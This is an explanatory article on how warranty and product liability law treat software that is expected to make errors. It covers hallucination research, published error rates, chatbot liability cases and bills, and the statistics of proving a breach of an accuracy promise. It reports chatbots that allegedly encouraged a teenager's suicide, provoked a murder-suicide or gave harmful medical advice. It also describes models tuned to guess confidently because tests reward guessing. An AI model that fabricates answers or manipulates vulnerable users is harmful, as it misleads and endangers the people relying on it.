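# Warranty and product liability law for software that is expected to make errors

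## What is an irreducible error rate, and which laws deal with it?

Warranty law and product liability law determine who pays when a product falls short of what its seller promised or injures someone. Warranty law is part of contract law, so it concerns dealings between a seller and a buyer. Product liability is part of tort law, which covers wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other. Judges and legislators shaped both with physical goods in mind, such as boilers, cars and bottled drinks. When a boiler bursts, something has usually gone wrong with that boiler or its design.

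A company that sells software to read X-rays, flag suspicious card payments or answer questions in plain language knows when it makes the sale that some of the outputs will be wrong, and the customer often knows it too. The news site The Decoder pointed out that Google prints the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" under the summaries its search engine generates. The error rate is the share of uses, or of uses of a stated kind, in which the software's output is wrong. The provider, which makes and supplies the AI system or other software, can be held responsible for errors, and so can the deployer, the business or professional (such as a bank or hospital) that uses the software to serve others.

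### Bugs and statistical errors

An ordinary bug is a mistake in a program's instructions. If a payroll program treats 2100 as a leap year, it does so on every run. A programmer can reproduce the fault, find the line and correct it without making anything else worse.

Statistical errors come from software that learned its behaviour from examples, and they cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. They often occur because the categories the software must tell apart overlap. Suppose a bank's fraud detector receives only the amount, place and hour of each card payment. Of every 100 payments of 900 euros made abroad at two in the morning, thieves make 30 and cardholders make 70. Letting all 100 through produces 30 false negatives (missed frauds), and blocking them all produces 70 false positives (false alarms). The amount, place and hour are the same for both groups, so no rule that uses only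 those facts can average fewer than 30 errors per 100 of these payments.

Noisy or missing input has the same effect. If static on a phone line drowns out the word "not", or a patient's file is missing the page that lists an allergy, the program never receives the fact that would have settled the matter.

The 30 errors are irreducible, meaning that they remain after every precaution available for a given task, design and state of knowledge. The number could change if any of these changed. For example, a detector that also received the location of the cardholder's phone could tell many of the travellers from the thieves, and would make fewer than 30 errors.

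(The line between a bug and a statistical error is not perfectly sharp. A classifier that misreads an image will usually misread it the same way tomorrow, so repeatability alone proves little. A better test is whether somebody can take the fault out without making other outputs worse.)

### Why chatbots make things up

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn the patterns of a huge body of text and generate new text from them. Their best-known failing is that they generate false statements and present them as fact, which is commonly called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to two stages of training. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

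In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. The proof that this leads to errors goes by way of an easier task, in which a program receives a statement and has only to classify it as valid or false. Any language model can double as such a classifier: one counts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would therefore have to be good at the classification task as well. Where the training text gives no basis for telling valid statements from false ones, the model will generate false ones. The bound is

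err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of answers that are wrong in the valid-or-false task. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in the text. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. This builds on Alan Turing's idea of using the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers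 also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Errors also have more ordinary causes. Training text contains mistakes, users ask questions unlike anything in it, and some problems are too hard for any computer. Sometimes the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly answered "1", so a better design removed an error that had looked statistical.

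The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to hold back when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because developers tune models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", with no deduction for a wrong answer. On such tests, a guess never scores worse than a blank. They looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering with less than 90% confidence lowers the expected score. They add that the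 ideal deduction might reflect the real harm a mistake does, but they think this impractical because harm varies with the application and the users. A court that awards damages does something similar, but case by case and after the harm has occurred.

### How irreducible is it?

An "irreducible" error rate is less fixed than the word suggests. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, meaning models as they come out of pretraining. A program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate anything, but it would be of little use to most people.

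OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors. Both 2025 models are now obsolete, but the tradeoff persists. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer without looking anything up, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

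Several studies have found that models also fabricate less when they can search for documents first, which lowers the error rate. Searching takes time and computing power, however, and does not reduce mistakes in arithmetic or counting. A model that finds no clear answer can still guess, and the usual tests still reward guessing.

With a classifier, the provider or the deployer can move the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The bank may well prefer to block all 100 night-time payments, because a false alarm means an annoying phone call for the customer, while a miss costs somebody 900 euros. That choice raises the error rate on those payments from 30% to 70%, but it may still be sensible, and courts weigh such trade-offs when they judge a product's design. An error rate therefore depends partly on the task and partly on which errors the provider decided to accept, and how many.

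### Measured rates in 2026

Published error rates for current models are hard to compare, mostly because testers use different denominators. On the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' factual knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, so a model that answers nearly everything correctly can still have a high hallucination rate.

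The error rate in the ordinary sense, the share of all questions answered wrongly, can be calculated using the test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and gets 68 answers in 100 right, which implies about 22 wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, which with its hallucination rate of 11% implies about 59 right and 5 wrong. Which of them is the more accurate product depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked. The questions are also deliberately hard, and for version 1.1 the firm removed those that had become too easy, so neither figure can be taken as the error rate in everyday use.

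Google's search summaries, called AI Overviews, are closer to everyday use. At the request of the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi tested them by running the SimpleQA questions through Google's search engine. The test covered 4,326 searches, according to the Miami Herald, and the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. But only 39% of the later summaries were both right and fully supported by the pages they cited. Because an unsupported claim can still be true, the 39% is a better measure of whether readers can check the summaries than of whether they should believe them.

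Google objected that real users do not ask such questions and that some of the reference answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about three points of that result on a cleaned-up version of the test that Google prefers. The 91% is probably a fair estimate for hard factual questions. The figure for support deserves more caution, because Oumi sells AI tools and used other AI models as graders, with a hand check on a small sample.

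Providers' own error figures can be unreliable. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not describe the benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the announcement that the figure changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, which is about as large as the 4.2% itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items. With 500 items, chance alone would put a range of roughly 2.5% to 6% around a measured 4.2%.

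OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published at launch, covers a separate test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately error-prone conversations are much higher than in production, so neither test gives a buyer the error rate for ordinary use.

Suppose the rate were far lower than any of these, at 0.1%. A service with 10 million uses a day would still produce 10,000 wrong outputs a day. Somebody who uses it 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, should expect about seven errors a year and has about a 99.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^7,300). This treats errors as independent, which they are not quite, since people who ask obscure questions will meet more of them. Most of the errors will be harmless. If one in ten thousand does serious harm, that is an average of one person a day, and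 the provider can predict the number fairly well without knowing who will be harmed.

### The legal routes

That person has several possible claims, which differ in who can sue, what they must prove and which losses they can recover. The outlines below mainly describe US law, though English law and the laws of EU countries have counterparts to most of these claims.

A seller's specific statement or promise about a product is an express warranty if it is part of the contract, and the buyer can sue if the product falls short of it. The buyer must prove the statement, the shortfall and the resulting loss, but not that anybody was careless. Damages cover the difference in value between the product as promised and as delivered, plus further losses such as lost profits, unless the contract excludes them. These rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales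 of goods that US states have adopted with variations.

A merchant who makes no specific promises still gives the implied warranty of merchantability, a promise the law adds to the sale that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. The buyer has to prove that the goods were unfit on delivery, and can recover the same kinds of loss. Sellers can often exclude this warranty with a disclaimer in the contract.

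A negligence claim does not require a contract. Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care, such as a patient or a passer-by, can sue, but they must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Compensation is mostly for injury and property damage.

Under strict product liability the claimant does not have to prove carelessness either. Anyone injured by a defective product, including a bystander, can sue its maker, and in the US usually its seller too, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Liability covers injury and damage to other property, but generally not damage to the product itself. In the EU, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) governs products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive governs older ones.

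Defamation law protects people about whom the output is false, whether or not they have used the software. In the US, claimants must show that the defendant communicated a damaging falsehood about them to someone else and was at least negligent about its truth. Public figures must instead show that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Claimants can recover for harm to their reputation and for the losses that follow from it.

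Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair and deceptive business practices. Public authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce these statutes, and many state statutes also let consumers sue. The main thing to prove is usually that a claim or omission was likely to mislead ordinary customers. Remedies include refunds, damages, fines and court orders.

Most software errors cost somebody money without injuring anyone, so the economic loss rule largely determines whether contract or tort law applies. Under this rule, a claimant can usually recover purely financial loss in contract but not in tort. The US Supreme Court gave the classic reasons in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a dispute about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that a commercial buyer can bargain over quality and insure against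 failure, so such complaints belong in warranty law.

A firm that overpays its taxes by 50,000 euros because a bookkeeping program misfiled its invoices will normally have to rely on whatever warranties its contract did not exclude. A patient who loses months of treatment because a program misread a scan can sue for negligence or under strict liability, even without a contract. Tort law generally does not cover purely financial losses like the firm's, but there are exceptions, notably for careless advice from people whose business is to supply information. Consumer protection statutes also often allow consumers to recover such losses.

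One of the 10,000 wrong outputs that the service with the 0.1% error rate produces in a day may harm someone. The product failed that person, but it also worked 99.9% of the time, as everybody expected and perhaps as the contract stated. The question under each of these routes is whether a court judges the single error or the rate.

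## Does the law treat software as a good, a product or a service?

The answer depends on the branch of law, and often on how the software reaches the customer. American contract law distinguishes goods from services, while tort law distinguishes products from everything else. Because the tests are separate, a court could treat a program as a good when the buyer complains about its quality, but not as a product when it injures somebody.

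How the law classifies software affects what a claimant has to prove. A sale of goods carries an implied warranty of merchantability, which the seller can breach without being careless. A service provider usually promises only to use reasonable skill and care. In tort, strict liability covers products, while a person harmed by a poor service normally has to prove negligence. A careful provider is not negligent, so the classification can decide the case when no amount of care would have eliminated the error.

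### Packaged, custom and cloud software

Article 2 of the UCC applies to transactions in goods, which are, roughly, movable things. Its drafters did not have computer programs in mind. Many contracts also mix goods with services, and most courts handle these with the predominant-purpose test, under which Article 2 covers the whole contract or none of it. The usual source for the test is *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), a dispute over bowling equipment that the seller had also agreed to install. The federal appeals court asked whether the contract was mainly for goods or for services. Someone who commissions a painting pays mainly for the artist's work, even though they receive a canvas, while someone who buys a water heater pays mainly for the heater, even though a plumber has to install it.

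(A few courts look instead at the part that went wrong. In *Anthony Pools v. Sheehan* (1983), Maryland's highest court let a homeowner rely on the implied warranty for a diving board that came with a new swimming pool, without asking whether the pool contract was mainly for construction work.)

Courts readily treated packaged software as a good. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court compared a program to an orchestra's performance, which is not a good, although a compact disc of it is. In *Rottner v. AVG Technologies* (2013), a federal court in Massachusetts applied Article 2 even without a disc, to a downloaded program that was supposed to find and repair faults on the buyer's computer.

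Courts have disagreed about whether custom software is a good or a service. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), the Indiana Court of Appeals held that an oil company had paid for a programmer's skill, much as a patient pays for a doctor's, and that the disks or tapes carrying the result were incidental. The programmers still lost, because the court also held that people who offer a skilled trade impliedly promise to have the skill. But in *Micro Data Base Systems v. Dharma Systems* (1998), a federal appeals court applied Article 2, which covers sales of goods, to a program that the seller had adapted for one customer, reasoning that labour goes into making any manufactured thing.

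With cloud software the customer receives only access, not a copy. Courts have decided fewer cases about it, and the decisions lean towards treating it as a service. A federal court in California held in *Simulados Software v. Photon Infotech* (2014) that a contract to adapt an exam-preparation program and turn it into a web application was for services. On this approach, a bank that installs a fraud detector on its own computers has probably bought a good. If it uses the same detector over the internet, as most customers use chatbots, it has probably bought a service and has a much weaker claim to the implied warranty of merchantability, although the detector makes the same errors. The seller's express promises bind it in either case, because ordinary contract law enforces them too.

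The predominant-purpose test can leave the buyer in a mixed contract with no implied warranty on the goods. Suppose a hospital pays $300,000 for a scanner and $900,000 for a subscription to a cloud program that reads the scans. A court may well find that the service predominates, and then the hospital loses the implied warranty even on the scanner. The 2022 amendments to the UCC address this problem for hybrid transactions, defined as single transactions that combine a sale of goods with services, with a lease of other goods, or with a sale, lease or licence of something other than goods. If the goods do not predominate, the parts of Article 2 that concern the goods themselves still apply to them, so the hospital would keep its warranty on the scanner and other law would govern the subscription. If the prices were reversed, Article 2 would apply to the whole contract, though a court could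 still apply other law to the subscription where appropriate.

Colorado, Indiana and Washington were among the first states to enact the amendments, in 2023. More than half of the states had done so by the end of 2025, including New York, whose governor signed its version that December. But the amendments do not settle whether software is itself a good. A contract for cloud access alone includes no sale of goods, so it is not a hybrid transaction, and how the law classifies it remains uncertain.

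English judges considered whether software is a good in *St Albans v. ICL* (1996). A council had set its local tax too low because a faulty program overstated the number of people who would pay it. One of the appeal judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, thought that a disk carrying a program is a good but the program alone is not. ICL's engineer had installed the program and taken the disk away, so on this view ICL had not supplied a good. Glidewell would still have read into the contract a promise that the program be reasonably fit for its purpose. For consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 avoids the question by treating "digital content" as a separate category with its own quality standard.

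### Charts and mushrooms

Tort lawyers needed a definition of "product" because the reasons for strict liability would also apply to many things that nobody calls products, such as surgery. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court set out those reasons in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending strict liability to social media, summarises his reasons as being that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public cannot, and that they can insure against the injuries and treat the premiums as a cost of doing business. This reasoning fits statistical errors in software rather well, since a provider can forecast how many there will be.

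The usual starting point is § 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1998. Under § 19 a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Services never count. The commentary suggests that courts faced with software might borrow the contract cases, in which mass-market programs are goods and programs written for one customer are services. (EU legislators chose a simpler course and named software as a product in the 2024 Directive.)

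Information is harder to classify. A book is a tangible thing that people buy, but a reader harmed by following its advice objects to the advice rather than the paper or binding. Courts therefore separate the physical object from the ideas in it. Most of the cases that show how they draw this distinction come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding that a navigation chart was a defective product because its drawings misled pilots who relied on them at a glance, even though its information was complete and correct. The chart was made by Jeppesen, which sells navigation charts to pilots. It showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, but one covered 15 miles and the other only three. An airliner crew was using the chart in 1964 when their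 plane crashed on that approach, killing all 29 people aboard.

In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a landing procedure the government had designed. A cargo plane had flown into a mountain in Alaska in 1973, killing its crew of six, and the plaintiffs argued that the procedure was at fault. The court treated the procedure as something like a component that Jeppesen had built into its own product. A different appeals court had already extended strict liability to a plain factual error in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), where the chart showed a landing guidance system at an airport that had none.

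In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms to eat. The court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, but classed them as technical tools like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The judges feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas and theories. The negligence claim also failed, because the court found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

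This distinction may not hold up. A forager uses a field guide much as a pilot uses a chart, to look up a fact and act on it. The two Jeppesen cases in the Ninth Circuit and *Winter* probably all depend on whether people use the thing as an instrument or as something to read and think about. The *Winter* judges also said in passing that software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed might be treated like the charts.

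### From an algorithm to a chatbot

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that a risk-assessment algorithm was not a product under the state's product liability statute. New Jersey courts used the Public Safety Assessment, a statistical tool from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. June Rodgers sued after a man released before trial allegedly murdered her son days later. The Third Circuit borrowed the definition in § 19 and held that the tool was not a product because it was not distributed commercially and because it consisted of information and recommendations, for which strict liability would raise free-speech concerns. Rodgers argued that the tool was unfit for its purpose, but the court answered that the statute covers defective products, not everything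 that causes harm or fails to work. The opinion is non-precedential, so it does not bind later panels, and its point about commercial distribution would not help a company that sells its software.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI-generated characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando, Florida, to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service.

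Judge Anne Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, images or words as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), for example, a Connecticut court rejected a product claim by a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But Conway also relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim was about the app itself, not any idea in it.

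She then sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned what the characters had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore concluded that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Conway was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which weakened the free-speech argument that had influenced *Winter* and *Rodgers*.

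The ruling has limited weight as precedent. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and a trial court's decision binds no other court. Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that early wins like this give plaintiffs false hope. Still, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as an extension of the social media cases, in which courts had already begun to look at what a platform's features do.

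### The disputes of 2026

The question has since come up in California, where Judge Stephen Murphy signed an order in February 2026 in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brought together suits against OpenAI from several of the state's courts. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review, which lists the choice between product and service among four unsettled questions in these cases. The article's suggestion that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would decide the cases seems too strong, because the negligence claim in *Garcia* survived on separate grounds. The company there had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.

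Google has attacked the distinction drawn in *Garcia* more directly. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports on a motion Google filed in May in a suit over another suicide, which argues that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. On this view, a chatbot differs from a pilot's chart because it writes a new text each time instead of giving every buyer the same one.

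This year's procedural rulings have let cases proceed without deciding whether software is a good, a product or a service. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The court refused, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI's request was based on a related case in state court, not on whether ChatGPT is a product. In China, by contrast, a court in Hangzhou has classed a chatbot as a service.

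### Is a wrong answer a malfunction or a bad idea?

These suits are mostly about emotional manipulation. The distinction is harder to apply to an ordinary wrong answer, and a case about one has reached the courts. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

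On its face this resembles *Winter*, because someone was harmed by believing a text whose only defect was what it said. *Rodgers* supports the same result, since there too a program had generated the bad recommendation.

But the reasoning in *Winter* fits chatbots poorly. The judges wanted to protect people who share their thoughts, and no person had the thought that the pastor read. (Users may have a free-speech interest in receiving the output, and Conway let Character Technologies argue on their behalf.) People also use chatbots as instruments. A nurse who asks one to convert a dose from milligrams per kilogram wants a number to act on, as a pilot does from a chart. If the number is wrong, the software has failed to yield the result it was designed to yield, and the number hardly seems like an idea. When the same nurse asks whether assisted dying is ethical, the answer looks much more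 like a page of a book, so a single label for the whole chatbot would be wrong for one of these uses.

Under *Garcia*, the pastor can instead attack the design decisions that made the false sentences likely. He could argue, for example, that the developer tuned the model to answer when it should have said "I don't know", or released it without a reliable way of sending people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor. But almost any chatbot output can be traced to some design choice, so a skilled lawyer can turn nearly every complaint about content into one about design. If courts allow that without limit, the exception for ideas will have little effect.

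The way a claimant frames the case also changes what the court judges. A claim about the sentence concerns a single error, which the rule in *Winter* keeps out of strict liability. A claim about the design concerns the system, and the natural evidence is how often it errs and how much less often it would err with a different design. An irreducible error fits neither claim well, because *Winter* excludes the claim about the sentence and no better design was available that would have prevented the error, unless the claimant can persuade the court that the software should not have answered that kind of question at all.

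### Bills that would settle the label

In September 2025 US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would make every AI system a "covered product" under federal law, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The definition includes any software that helps make predictions, recommendations or decisions by statistical or other computational methods, so it would probably cover the risk tool in *Rodgers*. The definition does not require the software to be distributed commercially.

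The bill also addresses the argument that nobody designed a particular output. A system's "design" would include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors." Claimants could sue over a lack of reasonable care in design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defective condition that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, which would set aside much of the economic loss rule. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, and the bill would preempt state law only where the two conflict.

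Classifying software as a good, a product or a service would not decide every case about a wrong answer. A claimant suing over careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk, and no such design exists for an irreducible error. The claimant could avoid proving this only if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

In mid-2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they bring claims against companies that develop AI, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu,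 2026).

New Jersey, whose product liability statute was at issue in *Rodgers*, may act sooner. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes Assembly Bill A5607, which would class chatbots as consumer products. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026, and in mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It follows a model bill by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay.

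Under A5607, providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots does not injure a user, and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. This goes further than the federal bill on the point that matters most for software with a known error rate. Read literally, A5607 would make a provider liable for a single harmful answer, however rare such answers were. Providers would owe this duty to users, though, so a bystander such as the mother in the murder-suicide case might still have to rely on the older law.

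## What does a seller who states an accuracy figure promise?

A seller's specific promises are binding whether a court treats a fraud detector as a good or a service. For software that makes errors, the most specific promise is usually a number, such as "99% accurate." A buyer who tries to enforce that promise has to settle several questions that the number leaves open.

### Facts, sales talk and samples

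Under New York's UCC § 2-313 (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014), a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample or model, if that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not need to use a word like "guarantee" or intend to create a warranty, but opinion or praise alone does not create one.

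A vendor who states in a brochure that a program is "99% accurate on scanned invoices" has affirmed a fact, because somebody can check it, while one who calls the program "remarkably accurate" has only praised it. The case notes in OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* include a case in which a seller created a warranty by saying that a hay baler was two years old and had been in use for only one.

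A buyer need not show reliance on a particular statement for it to become part of the "basis of the bargain," according to the UCC's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the statute. Anyone who wants to keep the statement out of the contract needs clear proof. Some courts require reliance anyway. Technical specifications can count as descriptions, so an accuracy figure in a data sheet may bind the seller as firmly as one in the contract. Under the same comments, a form that disclaims "all warranties" cannot cancel the description of what the seller agreed to sell.

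Sellers can also warrant other people's figures. In *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977), a dispute over a boat, the Oregon Supreme Court held that a seller who brings a third party's statement into the bargaining can be bound by it. A vendor who quotes a model developer's published score is in much the same position.

A demonstration may also be a warranty. If a vendor runs 50 of the buyer's invoices through the program and gets all 50 right, the buyer could argue that they were a sample. Under the comments, a seller must draw a sample fairly from the existing bulk, but some exhibits only suggest what the goods are like. A demonstration on invoices that the vendor chose is probably only suggestive, so a buyer would do better to pick the invoices.

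### What "99% accurate" leaves open

A program's error rate depends on its inputs. Suppose a program misreads 0.5% of typed invoices and 5.5% of handwritten ones. On a test set in which one invoice in ten is handwritten, its error rate is 1%. A builders' merchant who receives half of its invoices handwritten will see an error rate of 3%. If the seller advertised 99% accuracy, it has broken its promise only if that figure referred to the merchant's invoices rather than the test set. A court would ask what the buyer could reasonably have understood, and an unqualified figure in an advertisement to builders' merchants most naturally refers to the invoices that builders' merchants get.

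How errors are counted matters as much. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate and misses every case, so a buyer of a classifier needs separate figures for false negatives and false positives. For generated text, the figure depends on whether it counts statements or whole documents. If a hospital summary contains 20 statements and each has a 99% chance of being right, the seller can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though about 18% of the summaries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^20, treating the errors as independent).

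A warranty on goods normally describes them as they are on delivery, so a fraud detector that was 99% accurate on delivery in January and 95% accurate in October, because thieves had changed their methods, may still comply. Under UCC § 2-725, the buyer has four years from delivery to sue, even if nobody could have noticed the fault, unless the warranty explicitly extends to future performance. A promise about a cloud service more naturally covers every month of the subscription, during which the provider can also replace the model overnight.

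On any ordinary reading, a single error does not breach a promise that software is "99% accurate", because the figure means that one output in 100 will be wrong. The law has long dealt with a similar product, farm seed. Seed labels in the United States state a germination rate, and nobody thinks that one dead seed breaches a 90% label. Federal regulations also set tolerances for these rates, because two honest tests of the same lot will differ by chance. By contrast, a seller who promises that a program "detects every duplicate invoice" breaks that promise if the program misses one.

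### Proving the shortfall

Under UCC § 2-607, a buyer who has accepted goods bears the burden of proving a breach. To prove that software falls short of a stated accuracy rate, the buyer has to test a sample of its outputs.

If the seller promised 99% accuracy and the buyer checks 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, a program that is exactly 99% accurate will make 10 errors on average. It will make 14 or more about 13% of the time, so 14 errors are weak evidence of a breach. It will make 18 or more only about 1.4% of the time, so 18 errors are fairly strong evidence.

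The 13% is the chance of seeing 14 or more errors if the promise were true, but a civil court must decide whether the promise was more likely than not false. A judge who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should conclude from 14 errors that the true rate exceeds 1% with a probability of about 92%. A judge who thinks that most sellers test before they advertise would start out more sceptical that the promise was false and end up less sure. American courts have no fixed cut-off for warranty cases. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), which concerned the selection of grand jurors, the US Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. Here the standard deviation is about 3.1 errors, so 14 errors fall well short of that range and 18 fall inside it.

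A buyer who tests a small sample will rarely detect that a program is moderately worse than its seller promised. In the table, the buyer complains only when the result would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the program were as accurate as promised.

| Outputs checked | Errors expected at 1% | Errors needed to complain | Chance of catching a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | about 14% |
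| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | about 70% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 122 | almost 100% |

A buyer who checks 100 outputs will usually miss a program that errs twice as often as promised.

A larger sample does not correct for bias. Buyers tend to collect the errors that somebody complained about. If a firm ran 50,000 invoices through the program and its staff reported 300 mistakes, that is fewer than the 500 a 1% error rate would allow, but the staff may have noticed only half of the mistakes, and finding out requires a random sample. Errors also come in clusters. If all 18 errors in a sample come from one supplier with an odd invoice layout, they are little better as evidence than a single error, since another sample without that supplier might contain none. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. If the human checkers wrongly mark 1% of correct outputs as errors, a perfect program will appear to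 be 99% accurate.

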